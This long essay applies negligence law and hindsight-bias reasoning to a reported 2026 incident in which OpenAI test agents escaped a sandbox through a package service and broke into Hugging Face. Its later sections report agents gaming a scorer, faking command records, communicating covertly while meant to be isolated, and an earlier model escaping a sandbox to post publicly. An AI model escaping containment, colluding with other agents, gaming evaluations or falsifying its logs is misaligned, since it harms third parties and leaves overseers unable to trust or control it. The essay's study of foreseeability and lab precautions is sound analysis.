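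In economists' common notation for accidents, *x* is what someone spends on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, and *H* is the harm it would do. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)H*. If *q(x)* is the chance that a court finds against the person after an accident, that person's own expected cost is *x + q(x)p(x)H*. Because *q* is usually less than one, people bear only part of the harm they risk, which gives them an incentive to take too little care. But *q* also falls as *x* rises, so extra care protects them from a mistaken verdict, and this incentive to take too much care can be larger or smaller than the first.

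When a court treats the accident as evidence of carelessness, it raises *q*. On average, a driver who has crashed will seem to have been going faster than she was, whatever her speed. This overestimate may help if drivers would otherwise take too little care, but it does harm if they already take too much. Pelled concludes that although outcomes are real evidence, courts should disregard them in most cases. The exceptions are when people would otherwise comply too little and when the outcome could count either for or against the defendant.

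Wittlin is more optimistic, and expects more accurate verdicts to increase the legal risk of carelessness and reduce that of reasonable conduct. Pelled's argument gives an engineer or journalist no reason to ignore the escape when judging whether one particular sandbox was carelessly designed. The argument matters much more to a court or legislature choosing a rule, because labs will plan around that rule.

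### One run or a hundred thousand

So far this report has treated each sandbox as either failing or holding, but a lab may use the same sandbox for many tests. Suppose each test run has a 1 in 50,000 chance of an escape. Someone asked about a single run could honestly say that an escape is very unlikely. But over 100,000 independent runs, the chance of no escape is (1 − 1/50,000)^100,000, or about 14%. The chance of at least one is about 86%, and the average number of escapes is two.

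An escape was therefore unlikely in any one run but likely over the whole programme. Whoever approved the programme should have expected an escape and planned for it, though someone who approved only a single run could fairly blame bad luck.

The number of runs also affects what we can infer about the sandbox from an escape. Suppose the chance of an escape in each run is 1 in 50,000 for a careful sandbox and 1 in 2,500 for a careless one. After 100,000 runs, a careless sandbox has almost certainly had at least one escape, but a careful one probably has too. If one sandbox in five is careless, learning of at least one escape raises the probability of carelessness only from 20% to about 22%. The number of escapes would be much better evidence, since a careful sandbox would average two and a careless one forty.

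All this assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that an escape in one doesn't change the chance of an escape in another. Real test runs often share software and settings, so one flaw can affect them all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the sandbox has a hidden flaw that lets out one run in 5,000, and that without the flaw, no run escapes. The chance of an escape in any given run is still 1 in 50,000. But the chance of at least one escape in the whole programme is about 10% instead of 86%, because there is a 90% chance that the flaw doesn't exist. If it does exist, the lab can expect about twenty escapes.

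In the extreme case, a single wrong setting opens the sandbox in every run. If the setting has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being wrong, the whole programme also has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of trouble, but a wrong setting would expose all 100,000 runs.

Independence also affects what a lab should do after the first escape. If the runs are independent and the lab's figure is right, the next run is no more dangerous than the last. With the hidden flaw, the first escape proves the flaw exists, and every further run is ten times as risky as the lab first estimated.

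### Two careless designers, one escape

Suppose two designers build equally careless sandboxes for similar tests. An agent escapes from the first and wrecks a hospital's records, while the second happens to hold. Does the first designer deserve more blame?

Philosophers call this a problem of moral luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), it occurs when we can correctly judge someone morally even though much of what we judge them for was beyond their control. Most of us feel that a drunk driver who skids into a child deserves more blame than one who skids into a tree, even though it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not control.

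Luck affects what people intend as well as how things turn out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Judging people only by their intentions, an idea that goes back to Adam Smith, therefore doesn't remove luck from the judgment. Thomas Nagel pointed out that people are also lucky or unlucky in their circumstances, their character, and the causes that made them act as they did. For example, a designer may have been careless only because a manager allowed a week for a month's work.

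Other philosophers accept that luck can change how much blame a person deserves, as the title of Hartman's book *In Defense of Moral Luck* suggests. Elsewhere, Hartman observes that people who hold the most common positions accept some kinds of moral luck and deny others, and argues that they cannot then reject the other kinds as unfair.

In *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*, Levy (2015) tries to explain why we blame people more when their actions cause harm, even though we also think luck shouldn't affect blame. On this account, blame evolved to protect cooperation by picking out people who were likely to cheat again. A person's desires and beliefs best predict that, but people have reason to lie about their motives, so our ancestors came to treat the harm someone caused as evidence of them. We still do this automatically, even when a philosopher stipulates that two drivers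 were equally reckless and only one caused harm. Levy concludes that we should ignore the harm once we have better evidence of the person's state of mind. Similarly, investigators who have the full plans of a sandbox can ignore the fact that it failed when they judge its design.

Critics reply that if harm were only a stand-in for missing information, the feeling should go away once we have all the facts, and it doesn't. People even have it about themselves, although they hardly need evidence of their own intentions. Levy answers that the mental process behind the feeling isn't affected by what else we know, much as an optical illusion persists after we have measured the lines. That would explain why the feeling lasts, but so would the view that results do matter. Levy admits that the theory is somewhat speculative and that hindsight bias might explain some of the same judgments.

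The intuition that a worse outcome deserves more blame may be weaker than either side of the moral luck debate supposes. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) found that the vast majority of people who directly compared a lucky and an unlucky person thought them equally blameworthy. The outcome did affect people who judged only one of the two, and Nobes (2023) asks whether such effects are hindsight bias or more rational updating.

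If Levy is right, the two designers deserve the same blame, and how much depends on the likely consequences of what they did, not the actual ones. If each had approved a single run with a 1 in 50,000 chance of an escape, both should get the lighter blame we would give the designer whose sandbox held. If each had approved 100,000 independent runs and serious harm was likely to follow, both should get the heavier blame we would give the designer whose sandbox failed.

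## Court cases on accidents nobody predicted

Courts would treat those two careless designers differently, because the one whose sandbox held hurt nobody and so owes nothing. When somebody has been hurt, judges try to assess the defendant's conduct much as Levy would, by its likely consequences at the time. Viscount Simonds wrote for the Privy Council in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961) that "after the event even a fool is wise", but that only the foresight of a reasonable person can determine who is responsible.

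Judges have found it hard to say whether a reasonable person must have foreseen the exact accident or only something like it. Many of the leading cases are British and don't bind the American courts that would hear most claims against AI companies, but American law has dealt with the same problem in similar terms.

### The invisible cracks

On 13 October 1947, two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield and were left permanently paralysed from the waist down. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, had injected their spines with an anaesthetic that came in sealed glass ampoules. The hospital kept the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant, because a needle that touched a dirty ampoule could infect the patient. Phenol had seeped into two ampoules through cracks too fine to see, and it destroyed the men's nerves.

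Graham knew that phenol in the spine would be terrible, and he inspected each ampoule for cracks before using it. Like competent anaesthetists in general at the time, he did not know that liquid could pass through an invisible crack in glass. A warning appeared in a textbook only in 1951. The Court of Appeal in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) therefore found no negligence. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital which carried on in the same way after the warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

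The court excused Graham's ignorance only because his profession shared it. Lord Justice Morris wrote that a court should consider both what the doctor knew and what he ought to have known, and should look at the medical literature of the time. For a sandbox, the equivalent literature would include published security warnings and other labs' reports of earlier escapes.

Denning also thought that two men who go in for minor operations and come out paralysed can demand an explanation, and that if they get none, a court may infer negligence from the accident itself. (Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".) But once the court knew how the phenol had got in, it had to decide from those facts whether anyone had been careless, and the accident no longer counted as evidence. Denning reached, without Bayes' rule, the same view of outcomes as the calculation about investigators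 who can read a sandbox's plans.

### When others took the precaution

Putting a strong dye in the phenol would have saved both men, because a contaminated ampoule would have changed colour. Some other hospitals did this, and Graham could have arranged it just by asking a nurse. The patients' barrister mainly attacked Graham for not doing so. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because Graham had never heard of using a strong dye for this purpose. Lord Justice Somervell even thought the dye's low cost counted in Graham's favour, since a doctor who suspected the danger would have had every reason to order it.

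An American court had reached the opposite result on facts that look similar. In March 1928, two tugs were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. According to *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, the trial judge blamed the tugs for not having radios that could receive weather warnings. Four other tows had taken shelter, at least partly because of the forecast.

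The tugs' owner could point out that only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand answered that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a useful device, so "Courts must in the end say what is required" (quoted in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, an economics course handout).

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that voluntary guidelines, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks, may already carry legal weight. A court can ask what was reasonable instead of what was usual, and guidelines are evidence of what is reasonable. That seems right, but the paper also describes going without a radio as common practice, whereas Hand found "no custom at all". Some tugs had radios and some didn't, so he only needed to say that those with radios were right and the others "too slack". His famous remark that some precautions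 are required even if everybody neglects them went further than the decision needed.

In both cases some others had taken a cheap precaution that the defendant had not, but the tugs' owner lost and the anaesthetist, Graham, won. The tugs' owner knew about storms and what a radio was for, whereas Graham didn't know about the danger that the dye would have revealed. So if a lab leaves out a precaution that other labs take, a critic also needs to show that the lab knew of the danger or should have known. The other labs' practice may help to show this, if the lab could easily have found out about it.

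### Small risks and cheap precautions

Someone who knows of a danger doesn't have to remove it if doing so would be too expensive. Two appeals about a single fire in Sydney Harbour illustrate this. In October 1951 the engineers of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil overflow into the water. It drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two other ships. The wharf's manager stopped the welding, asked for advice, was told the work was safe and resumed it. Two days later the oil caught fire, probably because hot metal had landed on something flammable floating in it.

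The wharf's owner sued and lost. The trial judge had found that the ship's engineers could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, rejected an older rule, known as *Polemis*, that made a careless person liable for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. From then on, a careless person was liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen.

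The owners of the two ships sued over the same fire and won in the Privy Council in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966). A different trial judge had found that the engineers would have thought a fire possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. The evidence had changed because the shipowners, unlike the wharf's owner, could argue that the danger was foreseeable without implicating themselves. The wharf owner's manager had restarted the welding, and in New South Wales at that time, a claimant who was partly to blame got nothing.

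A court's finding that something was unforeseeable may therefore reflect which evidence the claimant had an interest in presenting. A contractor that helped a lab run a test and saw the same warning signs as the lab would face the same difficulty as the wharf's owner if it later sued.

To decide whether such a remote possibility was enough to make the engineers negligent, the Privy Council compared the fire with *Bolton v Stone*, a 1951 case in which a cricket ball flew out of a ground and badly injured a woman in a quiet road. Balls had reached that road about six times in 28 years, so the club could foresee that it would happen again. But the chance of hitting anyone was so small that the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, thought the club could reasonably ignore the risk. The Privy Council explained that a reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only for a good reason,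 such as the expense of removing it. The *Wagon Mound*'s engineer had no such reason, since he only had to stop an overflow that was illegal and wasting expensive oil.

Hand had already made this comparison in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the source of the formula that the flood experiment borrowed. In January 1944, six barges broke loose in New York Harbor after two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. Its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

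In Hand's symbols, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss, leaving out the precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand did not assign numbers to any of these. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that an attendant can't be expected to stay on his barge all the time. He concluded that somebody should have been aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

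Suppose a lab could add a second barrier to its sandbox for $2 million, and an escape would do $50 million of damage. The barrier would be worth its cost only if the probability of an escape without it were above 4%. If the risk was 2% given the information available at the time, the expected loss was $1 million, and the designer was right not to spend the $2 million. But a reviewer who knows about the escape may put the risk at 10%, much as many participants in the flood experiment seem to have overestimated theirs. The expected loss would then appear to be $5 million, and the designer would appear careless.

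If the lab had instead skipped a $5,000 check to confirm that nobody had connected the sandbox to the internet, the break-even probability for the same loss would be only 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The check was worth doing whether the risk was 2% or 10%, so hindsight bias of this size doesn't change the verdict. Hindsight bias is therefore much less likely to undermine a criticism when the omitted precaution was cheap than when it was expensive.

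These sums are correct only if the precaution removes the whole risk. If the second barrier would stop only half of all escapes, the break-even probability doubles to 8%. The calculation must also include the risk to everything the precaution would protect. With a 1 in 50,000 chance of an escape in each test run, the expected loss from one run is $1,000, which is too little to justify spending $2 million. Over 100,000 independent runs, the lab should expect two escapes on average and a loss of $100 million, far more than the barrier costs.

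Applying the formula still requires asking what people knew. The dye in *Roe* cost almost nothing, but no competent anaesthetist at the time could have estimated a risk that none of them had heard of. Judging a $5,000 check by itself can also mislead, since a designer choosing from 400 equally plausible checks would have needed $2 million to do them all.

### The exploding lamp and the erupting bath

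In November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended while they took a tea break. A tent covered it, and lit paraffin lamps stood around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took one of the lamps down the hole to explore. After they climbed out, the younger boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it back in. Paraffin escaped, vaporised and exploded, sending up flames thirty feet high. The boy fell into the hole and was severely burned.

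The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim because the experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords reversed that decision because the workmen should have expected that a child might play with a lamp and burn himself, as the boy did. Lord Reid called the lamp "a known source of danger", even though nobody could have predicted how it would cause the accident.

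He contrasted this with a variation on an earlier case, in which hot tea from an urn had scalded some children. If the ceiling had fallen and knocked over the urn, the building's owners would not have been liable on the ground alone that they should have moved the children out of the way, because the falling ceiling would have been the cause.

Nine months later, the Court of Appeal in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963) reached the opposite result. A factory was heating metal parts in a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Centigrade when somebody knocked the bath's asbestos-cement cover into the liquid. Nobody was worried, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned the people nearby, including Mr Doughty. Later experiments showed that above 500 degrees the material released water, which turned to steam. Factories in England and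 the United States had used such covers for more than twenty years without discovering this.

Doughty's lawyer relied on the case of the exploding lamp. He argued that everybody knew an object falling into the bath might splash someone, and that the eruption was only a more dramatic splash. Lord Pearce, who had sat in both cases, had called the lamp's explosion "but a variant of the foreseeable", though he thought it "quite unrealistic" to say the same of the eruption. A splash would have come from the cover hitting the surface and travelled about a foot, whereas the eruption came from a chemical change beneath the surface that nobody suspected. The cover, unlike the lamp, was therefore not a known source of danger.

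The trial judge had found for Doughty on different grounds. Everybody knew that *some* substances explode in such heat, he reasoned, so the factory should have taken every possible precaution to keep them out. Lord Justice Diplock objected that under this rule the explosion alone would be enough to put the factory at fault, however carefully it had checked its materials, which would amount to strict liability. Williams's inference from the escape that the sandbox was badly built is open to the same objection.

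The Privy Council doubted the decision in a 2004 case, according to *Doughty v Turner Ltd*, an online case summary.

### How to describe an accident

The choice of description seems to have decided these two cases. The boy should have lost if the first case was about a paraffin explosion, and Doughty should have won if the second was about burns from hot liquid leaving a bath. Lord Pearce warned in *Hughes* that demanding "too great precision" would be unfair to injured people, since accidents can happen in countless ways, but he gave no rule for how much precision is too much.

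One proposal is to describe an accident using only the details that affect whether the omitted precaution would have prevented it. The workmen in Edinburgh should have closed the manhole or left somebody on guard. Either precaution would have kept the boys away from the lamp, whether it was going to spill, smash or explode. Under this proposal, the right description leaves out the explosion and says only that a child got hurt playing with the workmen's equipment.

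Under this proposal, critics must at least name the precaution they wanted. Hand similarly considered what an attendant on the barge could have done. The attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, so his absence did not reduce what the owner could recover for the hole made by the propeller. But he could have called for the pumps, so the owner had to share the loss from the sinking.

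In the other cases, however, the proposal favours claimants too much. Keeping the cover out of the cyanide would have prevented the eruption, and keeping the oil out of the harbour would have prevented the fire, even if nobody could have known the oil would burn. Somebody at the hospital in Chesterfield had probably jolted the ampoules carelessly, and gentler handling would have prevented the paralysis. Yet Doughty, the wharf's owner and the two patients all lost. Used alone, the proposal brings back the old *Polemis* rule, because it makes careless people liable for any harm that the missing precaution would have happened to prevent.

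When he discussed the jolted ampoules in *Roe*, Denning asked whether the injury was "within the risk created by the negligence". Staff could expect to notice a cracked ampoule before anyone used it, so the only foreseeable risk of rough handling was wasted anaesthetic, and the paralysis was outside that risk.

American law has a similar rule in section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary published by the American Law Institute. The rule limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In the Restatement's example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The hunter was careless, and the child wouldn't have been hurt if he had kept the gun. But giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot somebody, so he isn't liable for the broken toe.

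In a better version of the proposal, therefore, the critic names the omitted precaution, says why a reasonable person would have taken it beforehand, and uses that reason to describe the accident. People guard a manhole so that children don't hurt themselves on the lamps or in the hole, and the boy's burns fit that description. The factory's reason to keep the cover from falling in was the risk of a splash, and the eruption doesn't fit that description. On the evidence in the first Sydney case, the only known reason not to spill oil was that it fouls things. In the second case, there was evidence of another reason, a small chance of fire.

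This gives the right answer in all these cases, though a critic could still cheat by making the reason vague. One safeguard is to require that the reason justify the expense and effort of the precaution. "Something might go wrong" applies equally to every precaution, so it can't show that a designer should have taken this one. Another safeguard is to look for reasons people wrote down before the accident, since they can't have tailored those to fit it.

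### What AI developers owe to outsiders

A victim can win a negligence claim only if the lab owed it a duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that under American law the lab generally does owe one. Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, or damage that person's property. This duty doesn't depend on a contract, so a lab can owe it to a company that has never heard of its tests.

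They admit there is little or no case law on developers of general-purpose AI, and nobody knows how courts will decide whether a victim's injuries were unforeseeable. They call foreseeability "nebulous and pliable" and say judges sometimes use it to avoid a result that seems unfair.

One of their invented cases is close to what happened in 2026. Researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a weakness in the test environment and damages machines around the world. The legal writers think it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law. They were using an escape from a test as an example two years before the Hugging Face break-in. That is fairly good evidence that the *kind* of accident was foreseeable, though it doesn't show which precautions a lab should have taken.

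Suppose an agent escapes through an unknown flaw in one part of a sandbox. If critics say the lab should have repaired the flaw, the lab has the same defence as the anaesthetist, because nobody can repair a flaw that nobody knows about. But they may instead say the lab should have put a second barrier or an alarm behind that part, because every security engineer knows that any complicated program probably has flaws its makers haven't found. Which flaw the agent used is then a detail, like the explosion of the lamp, and the lab's fault depends on whether the barrier or alarm would have been worth the expense and effort.

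The barges in *The T. J. Hooper* are a closer parallel to a sandbox than the ampoules are. Hand blamed the barges as well as the tugs because the barges' pumps had failed. He accepted that a gale can open "weak spots which no diligence can discover", so a leak alone doesn't prove that a barge was unfit for the sea. But barges have pumps because such leaks happen. A lab could still use the anaesthetist's defence if the type of danger was new, for instance if an agent got out by exploiting a physical effect in computer chips that no researcher had described.

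AI agents are also a little like the two boys. Lord Pearce said it is particularly hard to predict exactly what children will do with something tempting, and he treated this as a reason to demand less precision from the injured child. A lab that tells an agent to look for weaknesses should expect it to find some that the lab missed, so the lab can't easily excuse itself by saying it never imagined a particular one.

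### Where the comparison with physical accidents is weak

Unlike paraffin, an agent in a hacking test looks for weaknesses, and its chance of finding one depends on its skill, which the test is supposed to measure. So the lab can't estimate *P* in Hand's formula from experience, as the cricket club could by counting balls in the road. The lab may say that it had no reason to expect such a skilful agent, but its critics may reply that it should have built a stronger sandbox if it didn't know how skilful the agent was.

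Warnings also spread faster in software. A warning appeared in an anaesthetics textbook about four years after the accident, but a software company may publish a fix within days of learning about a flaw. After that, a lab that hasn't installed the fix can no longer call the flaw unknown, so a court might need to know the exact day the agent got out.

The number of possible victims also differs. A splash from the bath would have reached about a foot, whereas an agent on the internet could harm almost anybody online. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think it unfair to make a defendant pay an "enormous" or "indeterminate" amount.

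The most serious weakness is that the victims in these cases suffered injury or property damage, such as burns, paralysed legs, charred ships or sunken barges, while a computer break-in may cause neither. Its victim pays people to investigate, replaces its passwords and perhaps loses customers. In England and the United States, negligence law generally doesn't compensate people for purely economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury to them or damage to their property.

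*Spartan Steel v Martin*, a 1972 English case, shows how sharply courts can distinguish physical damage from purely financial loss. Contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory that melted metal. The factory could recover for the metal that spoiled in its furnace, but not for the profit it would have made on further melts while the power was off. One reason for the rule is that a single careless act can cost many people money, and a defendant could face claims from all of them.

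The rule has exceptions, and a victim might argue that data an agent deleted or corrupted is damaged property. That argument is harder to make for data the agent only copied, because the owner still has it. A lab could therefore build a sandbox carelessly, foresee this kind of break-in, and still owe the victim nothing in negligence. Laws against unauthorised computer access can let a victim recover the cost of an investigation, but they generally require the defendant to have acted knowingly. This may be why the first lawsuit against OpenAI alleges "willful blindness", not just carelessness.

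## OpenAI's sandbox as designed: what could have been known in advance

A court might never consider the question of fault if Hugging Face's losses were purely financial, but engineers still can. In August 2026 OpenAI published enough about its test environment for outsiders to judge the design by what people knew when the company was using it.

### The sandbox and its one opening

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. The containers had no direct connection to the internet. The one opening was the package service, Artifactory, which had its own internet connection. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own machines, using another company's software.

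This arrangement was partly a precaution. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the alternative was to let agents contact the public package libraries directly, and that an internal go-between reduced this contact. It is therefore a little unfair to describe the service as a security oversight.

Many runs shared a single login for the service, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could leave files there for one another. Some agents in the environment were filling in spreadsheets as a training exercise, while others were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. The hacking tests ran without the classifiers, and also without the standing instructions and automatic reviews that help limit what OpenAI's public products do.

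On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the package service by exploiting flaws OpenAI did not know about. By 13 July, they had taken over parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some of its private data and code.

OpenAI had more than one barrier around its agents, but the package service offered a way past them. In August OpenAI revealed that two agents had separately gained control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July. Network controls then stopped one of them from reaching the internet directly, and it went through the package service instead. Early accounts had blamed the package service alone. The Stack, a technology news site, wrote in July that the design of the sandboxes was not the problem, based on what OpenAI had disclosed by then.

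OpenAI's defence is that the controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". The strength of that defence depends on how good the understanding was, because the company is also responsible for what it should have found out.

### What people knew, and when

OpenAI has not said when it chose this design. Its earliest record of an agent putting its own file on the package service dates from 20 April 2026, so the design was in use by then. After an outage, the company rebuilt the service on 6 July with tighter rules and without the shared login, and it restarted the hacking tests the next day. If engineers learned something too late for the original design, they could still have used it in July.

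People knew these things before 20 April 2026:

- For decades, security engineers in general: sandboxes have flaws, and attackers find them. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, traces the problem back more than 30 years. Horatau, a security engineer, adds that modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, have further defences behind them because their builders expect them to fail.
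- For years, anyone who followed the public debate: AI models would one day be able to carry out complex attacks with many steps. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) attributes this warning to cyber and national security experts.
- 2019, staff at the security firm Horizon3.ai: a prototype agent that a founder was running at home got past a misconfigured firewall and began scanning other systems. The firm's chief executive, Snehal Antani, recounted this in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, in August 2026.

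These came before the July tests, though perhaps too late for the original design:

- April 2026, the public: a model at Anthropic had broken out of its sandbox. Gold, in *What went wrong*, recalls that Anthropic had told it to do so, but that it then emailed a researcher, which it was not supposed to be able to do.
- 11 May 2026, the public and OpenAI: the paper introducing ExploitGym appeared. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, notes that OpenAI had helped to run the tests and that its GPT-5.5 model had already exploited 120 of the 898 flaws.
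- Probably by June 2026, some staff at OpenAI: one of the company's own models had found a way out of a sandbox and posted its work on a public website. OpenAI described this in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July.
- From May 2026, some staff at OpenAI: agents were misusing the package service itself.
- 3 June 2026, the AI industry: agents can inherit weaknesses from their tools that the developer doesn't know about. This comes from Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief by an industry body that OpenAI helped to found.
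- 1 July 2026, OpenAI's sandbox engineers: a model might try to take control of its machine "in an overzealous fashion" while trying to help. Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said this in a conference talk.
- Date unknown, people at OpenAI: the company's training methods could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI had received this warning, according to the opening of the story in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*.

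Outsiders learned these only after the break-in:

- July 2026: which flaws the agents had used. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, pointed out to CNN that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the software had known about the way out.
- August 2026: how many agents had worked together.
- August 2026: an agent at the security firm Armadin had once tried to break out of the machine hosting its test because it thought the answer might be on the system behind it. The firm's Evan Peña told Axios about this without giving a date.

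The escape to a public website deserves the most weight because both the model and the sandbox were OpenAI's. The company had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the workplace messaging service. But the exercise's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed those. It took an hour to find a flaw that let it out of the sandbox, while earlier models had stopped trying at the same point.

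OpenAI paused staff access to this model and built a monitor that follows everything the model does during a task and can halt it. It restored limited access "several weeks" before 20 July. OpenAI published this account on the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, but most of the work described must have happened well before the break-in, so the account isn't just hindsight.

If the "understanding of the threat" was that agents stop when they are blocked, it was therefore out of date when the hacking tests restarted. The people running those tests may not have heard about the GitHub escape. That would reasonably excuse an individual engineer, but it is a poor excuse for the company, which could have told them.

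The Frontier Model Forum's brief is weaker evidence than its date suggests. It advises firms to give agents only the access they strictly need, but it is mostly about outsiders attacking agents in ordinary use. It mentions accidental harm by agents only to say that the same measures may help with it, and it acknowledges that restrictions make agents less useful. An OpenAI engineer who read it in June could reasonably have kept a package service, but would have found it harder to say afterwards that a hidden flaw in the service had been unthinkable.

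Bhardwaj's talk shows what OpenAI was focused on a week before the tests. He argued for giving each sandbox its own small virtual machine, so that an agent that took over the sandbox would still not control the computer underneath. He said this made escape harder but not impossible, and that security had to come before speed. The Stack criticised OpenAI for strengthening the sandbox while neglecting the "vulnerable bridge" across its boundary. The criticism is only partly fair, given the tighter rules of 6 July.

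### Claims to have known

Much of the criticism came from people who said in late July or August that they had seen this coming. Inquirer titled its article *AI models' loss of human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment*. Harry Thomas of the security firm Frenos, for instance, said after the disclosure that "the trajectory was foreseeable", as solomonh reports. He may well have thought so in June, but a statement made in July can't show that he did.

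Antani's claim is better because it rests on a specific event in 2019 that old records could confirm. But OpenAI could not have learned from that event unless Horizon3 had published the story earlier. A firm is also more likely to remember the one agent that got out than the many that did nothing interesting, and nobody has offered a count of both. The lesson of the 2019 breakout was to check the firewall, which would not have helped OpenAI much with an unknown flaw in a package service.

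Antani says that practitioners reacted to the labs' alarm with a "collective eye roll", but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes observers who called the Hugging Face break-in the first real case of a loss of control that researchers had long worried about. Both views can be right, because agents had left their test environments before, but one agent scanning a neighbouring network is very different from hundreds of agents breaking into another company.

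The warnings reported by the Financial Times would matter most if they could be dated to before the break-in, because they would show that people at OpenAI knew of the danger. Its sources said that earlier tests had shown models could escape their environments and attempt real damage. But they spoke anonymously after the break-in, and the warning they described was about how OpenAI trained its models, not about the package service. They also said that staff in testing and security were "unsurprised", which is what hindsight bias would lead people to say. A dated memo would be much stronger evidence than these accounts.

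Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, later told LBC that labs and government evaluators need to develop ways to contain agents, monitor them and warn the people affected. "None exist today," she said. If she is right, OpenAI was no worse than its peers. That resembles the anaesthetist's defence, except that Moussouris is describing a known danger without a good remedy, and a lab that knows of such a danger can also postpone the test.

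### What surprised an investigator

Ajeya Cotra helped investigate the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that OpenAI had brought in. Afterwards she listed five things she had been very wrong about at the start.

She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, or one agent to have created several helpers. The investigators discovered that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them had worked together to attack Hugging Face. She had also thought that reports of agents "leaving notes" might be garbled, but the main message board, one of several, held more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week.

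The agents' motive was another surprise. Cotra had assumed that they wanted the answers to the test, but they had already worked out a way to get the answer to any ExploitGym task. They believed that an automated scorer would also check *how* they had got it, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer. (According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer made no such check, so the whole effort gained them nothing.)

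Cotra had not expected agents to help each other at their own expense either, but some volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early. She also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another.

The scale and cooperation surprised Cotra, an expert who already knew that agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face. That knowledge should have made these details less surprising, so Cotra's reaction suggests that few people would have predicted them in June.

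But Cotra was reacting to an account of what happened, not making a forecast, so we can't tell from her list what chance she would have given, before July, to an escape through the package service. None of her five surprises is that an agent got out at all.

OpenAI also had information that Cotra lacked. It had trained the main model involved to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it knew that many runs shared a login to a service where agents could store files. OpenAI could have predicted that agents trained to cooperate might use this shared storage to do so, without foreseeing a society of 700 agents.

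### This flaw, some flaw, some harm

The incident was not foreseeable if it is described as a break-in at Hugging Face through particular flaws in Artifactory. The best argument against OpenAI under this description is that its own models, which it was about to test, were an excellent tool for finding those flaws. OpenAI could have had them search an offline copy of the package service and fixed whatever they found. It has since begun using its models to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

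That would have been a sensible check, and Ji likewise concluded that labs should search a system thoroughly. But OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, and no search finds everything. The company repaired one flaw in the service on 6 July, and agents got out through others two days later, so an engineer who relied on finding every flaw in advance would have failed even after a warning.

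The incident was foreseeable if it is described as an escape through *some* flaw in the one permitted connection, since undiscovered flaws are normal and the agents' task was to attack software. A large test also gives agents many chances to escape. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. The agents don't need to cooperate for this to happen, but cooperation makes the first success more dangerous because the others can copy it.

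OpenAI could object that its published figures gave no reason for such a high estimate. GPT-5.5 had exploited only 120 of the 898 flaws, about 13%, and ExploitGym shows agents the flaw they have to exploit. Finding a new flaw in a different program is harder. This objection is fair for the April design but less persuasive for July. By then, another OpenAI model had found a sandbox flaw in an hour, and the company was testing the new research model because it did not yet know what the model could do.

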